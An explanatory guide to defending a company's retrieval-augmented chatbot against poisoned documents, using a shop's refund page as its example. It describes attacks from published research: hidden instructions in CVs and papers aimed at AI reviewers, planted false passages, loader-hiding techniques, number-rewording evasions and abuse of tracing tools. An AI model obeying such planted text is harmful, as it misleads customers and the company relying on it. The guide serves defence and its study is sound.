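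The researchers attribute RAGForensics' failure to instructions in the poisoned text that misled the model judging it. RAGOrigin doesn't rely on a model's verdict on each passage, so such instructions have less effect. It took about two seconds per wrong answer, though on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs.

These error rates may not carry over to a company wiki, because the main tests used five planted passages per question, while someone who edits the refund page plants one. Both tools also need the false text to be present when they run, which is another reason to save the index before rebuilding it. Neither handles attacks meant to cause random errors instead of a chosen answer.

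Finding the passage doesn't prove there was an attack. An outdated page that lists 14 days would also support a wrong answer, and both tools could flag it. Each tool has a check for errors that come from the model's training. RAGForensics removes the flagged passages and reruns the question, and if the wrong answer remains, it attributes the error to the model. RAGOrigin runs the question without any documents and checks whether the model makes the same mistake. This method correctly identified 97% of errors that had no poisoning behind them. Neither check distinguishes a malicious edit from an honest one, so the investigator still needs the page history.

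An attacker can also misuse the tracing tool. If they report the correct 30-day answer as wrong, RAGOrigin may trace it to the genuine refund page and mark that page for deletion. Its developers recommend human review for this reason. At the shop, the support team should compare the flagged passage with the approved policy before anyone removes the passage.

Both tools trace an answer to a passage, but the only false part of a long passage may be a single number. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to locate the harmful text down to individual characters. If the wiki has kept the page's earlier versions, comparing them is a simpler way to find the changed number and the account that changed it.

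## Checking documents before they enter the index

Tracing tools start from a wrong answer, so a customer has usually read the false text before anyone looks for its source. The shop can also check documents before ingestion copies them into the index. It needs these checks even if every cell in the permission matrix passes, because someone with permission to edit a page can still write something false on it.

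Suppose a support employee's account changes the refund period on the returns page of a shop's wiki from 30 days to 180. The employee may have done it out of spite before leaving, she may have believed a forged email announcing a new policy, or an intruder may have used her stolen password. The wiki records the same permitted edit in all three cases, so the shop has to check the text as well as the permissions.

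### An admission procedure

Each new document goes through eight steps between the connector and the index. The fastest checks come first, so the slower ones have fewer files to process.

| Step | What a pass establishes | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept only listed sources | The document comes from a place the shop chose | False text in a listed source |
| 2. Verify the writer's identity | A known account submitted this version | A stolen account or a deceived employee |
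| 3. Check the hash or signature | The file is unchanged since approval or signing | Anything false that it already contained |
| 4. Extract and normalise the text | Later checks and the index use the same text | Ordinary false statements, and extraction errors |
| 5. Compare the visible page with the extracted text | The parser reads roughly what a person sees | False text in plain view |
| 6. Scan for instructions | The scanner recognised no command | False facts and unfamiliar wording |
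| 7. Compare claims with authoritative documents | The checked claims match the references | Claims without a reference, and errors in the references |
| 8. Admit, quarantine or send to a reviewer | The document met the collection's rules | Whatever the checks and the reviewer both missed |

The list in step 1 should name particular wiki spaces and folders, and the person responsible for each. An entry such as "the shared drive" is too broad. *DenialRAG* (2026) includes knowledge imported from third parties in the private content an attacker might reach, so a supplier's product manuals need their own entry.

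Step 8 depends on which check failed. The shop can reject a file if it comes from an unlisted source or has an invalid signature. If a scanner raises an alert, the shop quarantines the document in a storage area that no search can reach. If a claim contradicts a reference, a reviewer has to decide, because the reference may be out of date. The shop also quarantines a file if a check can't run, for instance because the file is password-protected. Otherwise an attacker could get past a scanner by crashing it.

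The procedure runs again whenever a document changes. It should also run after the parser is upgraded, since the new version may read text that the old one skipped. While a changed page waits for review, the index can keep the last approved version. This stops an attacker from removing the correct refund period, but if the approved version contains an error, the chatbot repeats it until someone approves the correction. Reviewers therefore need a way to withdraw the old version immediately without approving the new one.

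### Hashes and signatures

A hash ties an approval to one version of a page. It is a short string of characters that changes if a single letter of the file changes. Comparing hashes won't reveal a change if an attacker can also replace the recorded hash.

A digital signature makes this harder. The writer's software signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the text is true or that the key's rightful owner was using it. Patil (2026) states formally in *RAGShield* that if an insider can sign documents, a defence that checks only signatures stops none of the insider's false documents.

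A signature also stays valid after a document goes out of date. An attacker could resubmit last year's refund page, and the signature check would accept it. The signed data should therefore include a version number, and ingestion should refuse any version older than the current one.

The signature on a PDF covers the file but not the text that a parser extracts from it, and two parsers can extract different text from the same file. The ingestion pipeline should therefore record a hash of the extracted text as well as a hash of the file. If the text's hash changes while the file's hash stays the same, the parser's output has changed and the document needs checking again.

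### Text that readers cannot see

Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, tested how well document loaders, the programs that extract text for a RAG system, resist hidden content. Their PhantomText toolkit has 19 techniques for injecting or obscuring content in Word, HTML and PDF files. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios across five popular loaders. This rate applies to the loaders, so it isn't comparable with the rates at which PoisonedRAG and its successors changed answers. The attacks also worked on complete systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI Assistants.

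People already hide text in real documents. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, collected 113 documents with hidden instructions to language models. Most were CVs with instructions to recommend the applicant or research papers with instructions to give a good review. One paper's authors instead hid an instruction for AI reviewers to include a certain phrase, so they could tell if a reviewer had used a model.

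Murray's tool, PhantomLint, compares the text extracted from a page with the text visible on it. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of ten typical phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. For each match, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should appear and runs text recognition on that image. If text recognition doesn't find the passage, the tool reports it as hidden. The method works for white text, tiny text, text off the page and text under a picture, because it doesn't depend on how someone hid the words.

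PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 113 documents and correctly did not flag six documents whose instructions were visible. On 3,257 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference, it raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.09%. Murray found many of the 113 documents by searching the web for phrases much like those on the tool's list, so the detection result is weak evidence that the tool would catch instructions worded differently.

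Because of its phrase list, PhantomLint would also miss a hidden sentence giving a false refund period. The shop could drop the list and compare all the text on every page, but then any text-recognition error could raise an alarm. Comparing all the text would also take longer, and the tool already took 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop. At that speed, checking 10,000 papers a day would require eight laptops running around the clock.

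PhantomLint reports words that the parser reads but a person can't see. The comparison should also catch content that a person can see but the parser misses. For example, if a page shows its list of excluded products as a picture, the parser may skip the list, and the chatbot will promise refunds on those products.

Most scanners check a document only after its text has been extracted, when evidence such as the text's colour and position is gone. The detector in *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) combines this evidence from the PDF file's structure with the extracted words. On 2,919 test files, it caught 971 of the 973 with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones (4.0%).

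Half of the harmless files were each made from the same base document as an injected file. The detector was 95.9% accurate on the injected files and these matched harmless files, which implies that nearly all the false alarms came from the matched files, about 8% of which were wrongly flagged. A company whose ordinary PDFs have unusual structure might therefore see more false alarms than the 4.0% rate suggests.

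All the files were synthetic single pages from one generator. The detector also did badly on some unfamiliar methods. In a test with instructions hidden as acrostics, it scored the injected file higher than its harmless match only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

### Cleaning the text

An ingestion pipeline can also remove hidden text without checking whether it is malicious. In *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, Guo and Wei (2026) built 6,200 social-media-style web pages and measured how often a model followed instructions planted in them. The first cleaning method they tried strips hidden elements and risky attributes from the markup. The second normalises Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, and removes characters that take up no space on the screen.

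| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | Markup cleaned | Unicode normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden page elements | 34% | 12% | 33% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30% | 10% | 29% |
| Image descriptions | 28% | 11% | 27% |
| Labels for screen readers | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Zero-width characters | 23% | 23% | 8% |

The two kinds of cleaning work on different hiding places, so a store needs both. Neither helped much with screen-reader labels. When Guo and Wei added a prompt that required the model to ignore instructions in the documents and cite a source for each sentence, the average over all five rows fell from 25% to 5%. About half of the remaining failures came from visible commands, which cleaning is not meant to remove.

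Using both kinds of cleaning lowered the share of questions the system could answer by only about 2 percentage points. Cleaning the markup added 3.1% to the response time, and normalising added less than 0.5%. On 2,350 real web pages, with instructions adapted to the defences, cleaning the markup reduced the rate from 29% to 16%.

Normalisation can introduce errors. NFKC, the form Guo and Wei used, turns superscript digits into ordinary ones. If the refund page gives the period as "30¹ days", where the ¹ is a footnote mark, the index would contain "301 days". Ingestion should keep the original text and send a page to a reviewer if cleaning changes any number on it.

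### Scanners for planted documents

*CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners on six public collections. PromptGuard and DataSentinel read one document at a time and look for signs of prompt injection. CleanBase, the paper's own scanner, looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents. The table gives averages over the six collections. Its "explicit commands" come from an attack that openly tells the model what to answer.

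| Scanner | Genuine documents wrongly flagged | Explicit commands missed | PoisonedRAG documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 0% | 35.6% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 19.0% | 98.4% |
| CleanBase | 1.9% | 0% | 5.7% |

DataSentinel rarely flags genuine documents, but it misses almost every document that states a falsehood without giving an instruction. PromptGuard catches more of these but also flags over a quarter of the genuine documents. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.3% on a collection of scientific abstracts to 57.5% on HotpotQA. Its detection rate also depends on the test. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian ran PromptGuard on the text extracted from their PDFs, it found only 25% of the hidden instructions.

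A company therefore can't take a scanner's false-alarm rate or detection rate from a published table. It can measure false alarms by running the scanner on several hundred documents that people have already reviewed. To measure detection, it needs test documents containing the kinds of false statement that would hurt it most.

CleanBase links each document to the ten most similar ones, then keeps only the unusually strong links. The threshold is

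τ = μ + 2.5σ

where μ is the average similarity of the linked pairs and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the similarities vary. If three or more documents are all linked to one another, CleanBase flags the whole group. This suits PoisonedRAG, which plants five similar documents per question. After Jin and colleagues deleted the flagged documents from HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 6%.

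A single planted document has no other planted documents to group with, so CleanBase would normally miss it. Jin and colleagues argue that attackers who plant fewer documents succeed less often. This is true of PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG and AuthChain were designed to work with a single document.

The false alarms could also do more harm in a company than they did in the experiment. On Natural Questions, CleanBase wrongly flagged about 48,000 genuine passages, or 1.8% of the 2.68 million. Deleting them hardly affected the answers, because other passages held the same information. But a shop may have only one refund page, and several product pages written from one template could look like a planted group. The shop should therefore quarantine the documents CleanBase flags and let a person decide which to delete.

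Scanners should read the whole document before ingestion cuts it into chunks. *Confundo* (2026) describes how chunk boundaries can split planted text. The split can weaken an attack, but it can also leave a scanner with two halves of an instruction that each look harmless.

### Comparing claims with authoritative documents

A page that says 180 days instead of 30 contains no command or hidden text, and its embedding is almost the same as the genuine page's. Patil made 174 changes to the numbers in 12 passages about taxes and benefits and compared the embeddings before and after. The average cosine similarity was 0.999. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 gave a similarity of 0.9998.

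Patil explains this with a simple bound. Many models form a passage's embedding by averaging the representations of its n word fragments. If t fragments change, and no fragment's representation moves by more than B, the embedding moves by at most

(t / n) × B

If one fragment in 200 changes, the limit is B/200, however much the number changes. The proof assumes that a new number affects only its own fragments. In current models, each fragment's representation also depends on its neighbours, so the 174 measurements are better evidence than the proof.

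RAGShield therefore compares the numbers themselves. It turns each numerical statement into a record of the subject, condition, value and unit. The shop's refund rule would become (return period, headphones, 30, days). When a new document arrives, the software looks up other records on the same subject and condition. If at least two independent sources exist and none agrees with the new value, it marks the claim as suspicious. A conflict with a single source is also enough. If no other source mentions the subject, the claim stays unverified.

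A second check flags changes that come at an unusual time of year. The US tax authority, for example, announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in June is suspect. In a test with 100 attacks, this check alone caught 22.

On 2,742 passages from real tax publications, RAGShield caught all 430 altered claims, while a check based on embeddings missed 82%. But Patil altered only claims that appeared in at least two places. These made up 86 of the 199 distinct claims, so the result doesn't cover the other 113. The false-alarm test is also weak, because it used 100 general passages without any government figures, which left the software nothing to check. A fair test would use genuine updates, since every real change of policy contradicts the older documents.

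Patil also tried seven ways to evade the software, and 43 of 139 attempts succeeded. The successful ones wrote the number in words, abbreviated it as in "$15.5K", or gave it as a percentage of last year's amount. The software failed to recognise the number in all 43, but caught the manipulation whenever it did recognise the number. The ingestion pipeline could send policy pages to a reviewer if they contain amounts in words or percentages of other amounts.

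This check is weakest for the refund page. Other pages can be compared with it, but the refund page can only be checked against its previous version or with the person responsible for the policy. Comparing it with the previous version misses slow changes. Someone could raise the refund period by two days every week, and each edit would look minor. Ingestion should therefore compare the page with the last version that a person checked against the signed policy.

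### Why most alerts are false

The audio shop changes only a few pages a day. Suppose a large retailer uses the same procedure for 10,000 changed documents a day, of which 5 are poisoned. Its scanner detects 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones.

real alerts = 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

false alerts = 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95

The retailer gets about 105 alerts a day, and only about one in 22 points to a poisoned document, even though the scanner is right 99% of the time. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them takes almost nine hours a day. A reviewer who has just dismissed twenty false alarms may well dismiss the next alert too.

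The scanner also lets through a poisoned document every four days on average, or about 91 a year. Reviewers will not see these documents, and the alert log will not list them.

Most alerts would be false, mainly because so few documents are poisoned. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one genuine document in 2,100. None of the scanners that Jin and colleagues compared comes close. With 10,000 documents a day and average false-alarm rates, CleanBase would produce 190 false alarms a day and PromptGuard almost 2,800. DataSentinel would produce only 40, but if the poisoned documents resembled PoisonedRAG's, it would catch one about every 12 days.

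If two scanners with the retailer's rates made independent errors, requiring both to flag a document would reduce false alarms to one a day and still catch 90% of the poison. But scanners tend to make errors on the same documents. For example, a staff guide on prompt injection quotes the commands that both scanners look for, and a plainly written false fact may get past both.

The retailer can get more from its reviewers by dividing the documents into collections.

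| Collection | Changes per day | False alarms per day | Who reads the answers | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer policies | 20 | 0.2 | All customers | Every change |
| Staff guides | 1,980 | 20 | Employees | Every alert |
| Support tickets | 8,000 | 80 | Support staff | None; flagged tickets stay out |

Reviewing all 20 policy changes takes 100 minutes at five minutes each, and the alerts on staff guides take about as long. Together, these reviews take less than half the time needed to review every alert. More importantly, a person now sees every change to a refund period, including those the scanner would have missed. The drawback is that about 80 harmless tickets a day never become searchable. This is acceptable if the tickets mainly help staff find similar cases, but not if one of them might be the first report of a dangerous product fault.

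A collection merits full human review if it changes rarely and a false statement in it would cost customers money or endanger them. If a high-risk collection changes too often for full review, the retailer can have people review only changes to certain fields, such as prices, deadlines and payment addresses.

### Provenance records

Every admitted chunk should carry a record of its origin, so that a reviewer or investigator can check it later. For the refund chunk, the record might look like this:

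| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and version | Wiki, returns page, version 14 |
| Writer and time | Support contributor, 10:12 on March 3 |
| Approver | Support collection owner |
| Hashes | One of the original page, one of the extracted text |
| Parser | Name and version |
| Checks | Result of each step, with the scanner's version |
| Collection | Customer policies |

The parser and scanner versions are easy to leave out, but if someone discovers that a certain parser version reads white text, the shop can use the recorded version to find every chunk that came through it.

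For agent memory, OWASP's *AI Exchange* recommends recording each entry's origin and store partition, checking stored content again just before the model reads it, and rejecting or quarantining any entry that fails. The same measure works for document chunks. The ingestion process signs each chunk with a key that the database doesn't hold, and the search verifies the signature before passing the chunk to the model. An attacker with a leaked database key could still insert a chunk, but the search would reject it.

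The signature has to cover the embedding and the collection name as well as the text. Otherwise an attacker could change only a genuine chunk's embedding so that searches never return it. Even a complete signature doesn't show that someone has deleted a chunk or put back an old signed one, so the shop also needs a separate list of the chunks that should currently be in the index.

OWASP acknowledges that these checks take storage and time. They also depend on accurate input, because a false page that passes admission gets a valid signature too.

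*Data Provenance*, a guidance page from the US research organisation RAND, mostly collects advice from companies. It recommends tracking each document's origin from ingestion onward, and lists hashes, digital signatures, metadata and watermarks as ways to verify a document. It also suggests scoring how trustworthy a source is, using signals such as citation counts, institutional affiliation and how well the document fits the topic.

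RAND's first group of measures is sound, though the page gives no detection or error rates. The scoring signals are riskier if software reads them from the document itself, because an attacker could fake them. PoisonedRAG's documents closely match their topic so that they get retrieved, and AuthChain's documents include a claim of backing from a suitable institution. The shop should score a source only on facts it can confirm independently, such as which account submitted the file.

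D-RAG, a research system, decentralises provenance and access control using a blockchain, a shared log of which several parties keep copies. This is useful when several organisations contribute documents and none trusts another to keep the records. The audio shop runs its own wiki, so an ordinary log that nobody can edit would give it most of the same protection. Either kind of log can accurately record the history of a document whose contents are false.

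Proof-Carrying Answers extends the record to the chatbot's answer. This could help an investigator find out which version of a page the chatbot used, or whether an answer relied on text from outside the approved store, but it can't show that the page was accurate.

Xu and colleagues argue that defences should rely less on whether a passage looks odd and more on its provenance and what it does across many questions. The scanner results support this view. A well-written false refund policy looks normal, but its record may still show that it came from a customer's ticket.

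### Keeping fresh content without trusting it

Strict admission delays updates, which does more harm the faster the facts change. If reviewers work only on weekdays, a product recall published on Friday evening does not reach the chatbot until Monday. Strict admission can also shut out useful information from outside the company, just as blocking user-written sites left one research agent with fewer sources.

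This is a good argument against applying one strict procedure to everything, but a weaker one against separate collections, because the system can use a customer forum for tips on pairing headphones without using it to answer questions about refunds. The retailer can admit forum posts within minutes, after automatic cleaning and scanning, and keep full review for the policies.

The search itself has to keep reviewed and outside documents separate, because labeling them in the metadata does not by itself change which passages the system retrieves. For questions about refunds, prices or safety, the system searches only the reviewed collection. For other questions, it searches each collection separately and gives each a fixed number of places in the prompt. If outside content gets one of five places, an attacker who plants 50 forum posts can still get only one passage into the prompt. One passage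 can be enough to change an answer, so outside content should be excluded when a company policy covers the question.

Xu and colleagues mention RA-RAG, which weights sources by their credibility instead of applying a fixed rule. Weighting keeps more outside information available, but it is harder to test than a fixed rule, and a close match from a poor source might still outrank a loose match from a good one.

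Sorting the questions is the weak point. A customer who writes that her parcel came late and asks what she can do may be asking about delivery or about returning the headphones. A system that treats this as a delivery question might answer from the forum. A safer system searches the reviewed collection first for every question and uses outside content only when it finds nothing relevant there. An attacker can then influence answers only on subjects the company has not written about, and the support team can use the log of questions that needed outside content to decide which pages to write next.

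Content must also keep its trust level when software copies or rewrites it. For example, an agent's summary of a customer's ticket should stay in the ticket collection until it passes the checks that any new document must pass to enter a more trusted collection.

Urgent notices need a separate approval process. The retailer could let two policy owners jointly publish a recall at any hour, with the automatic checks still running and the scanner's alerts going to the owners. The notice would expire after 48 hours unless a reviewer confirmed it. An attacker would then need access to two owners' accounts, and false text published this way would expire even if nobody noticed it.
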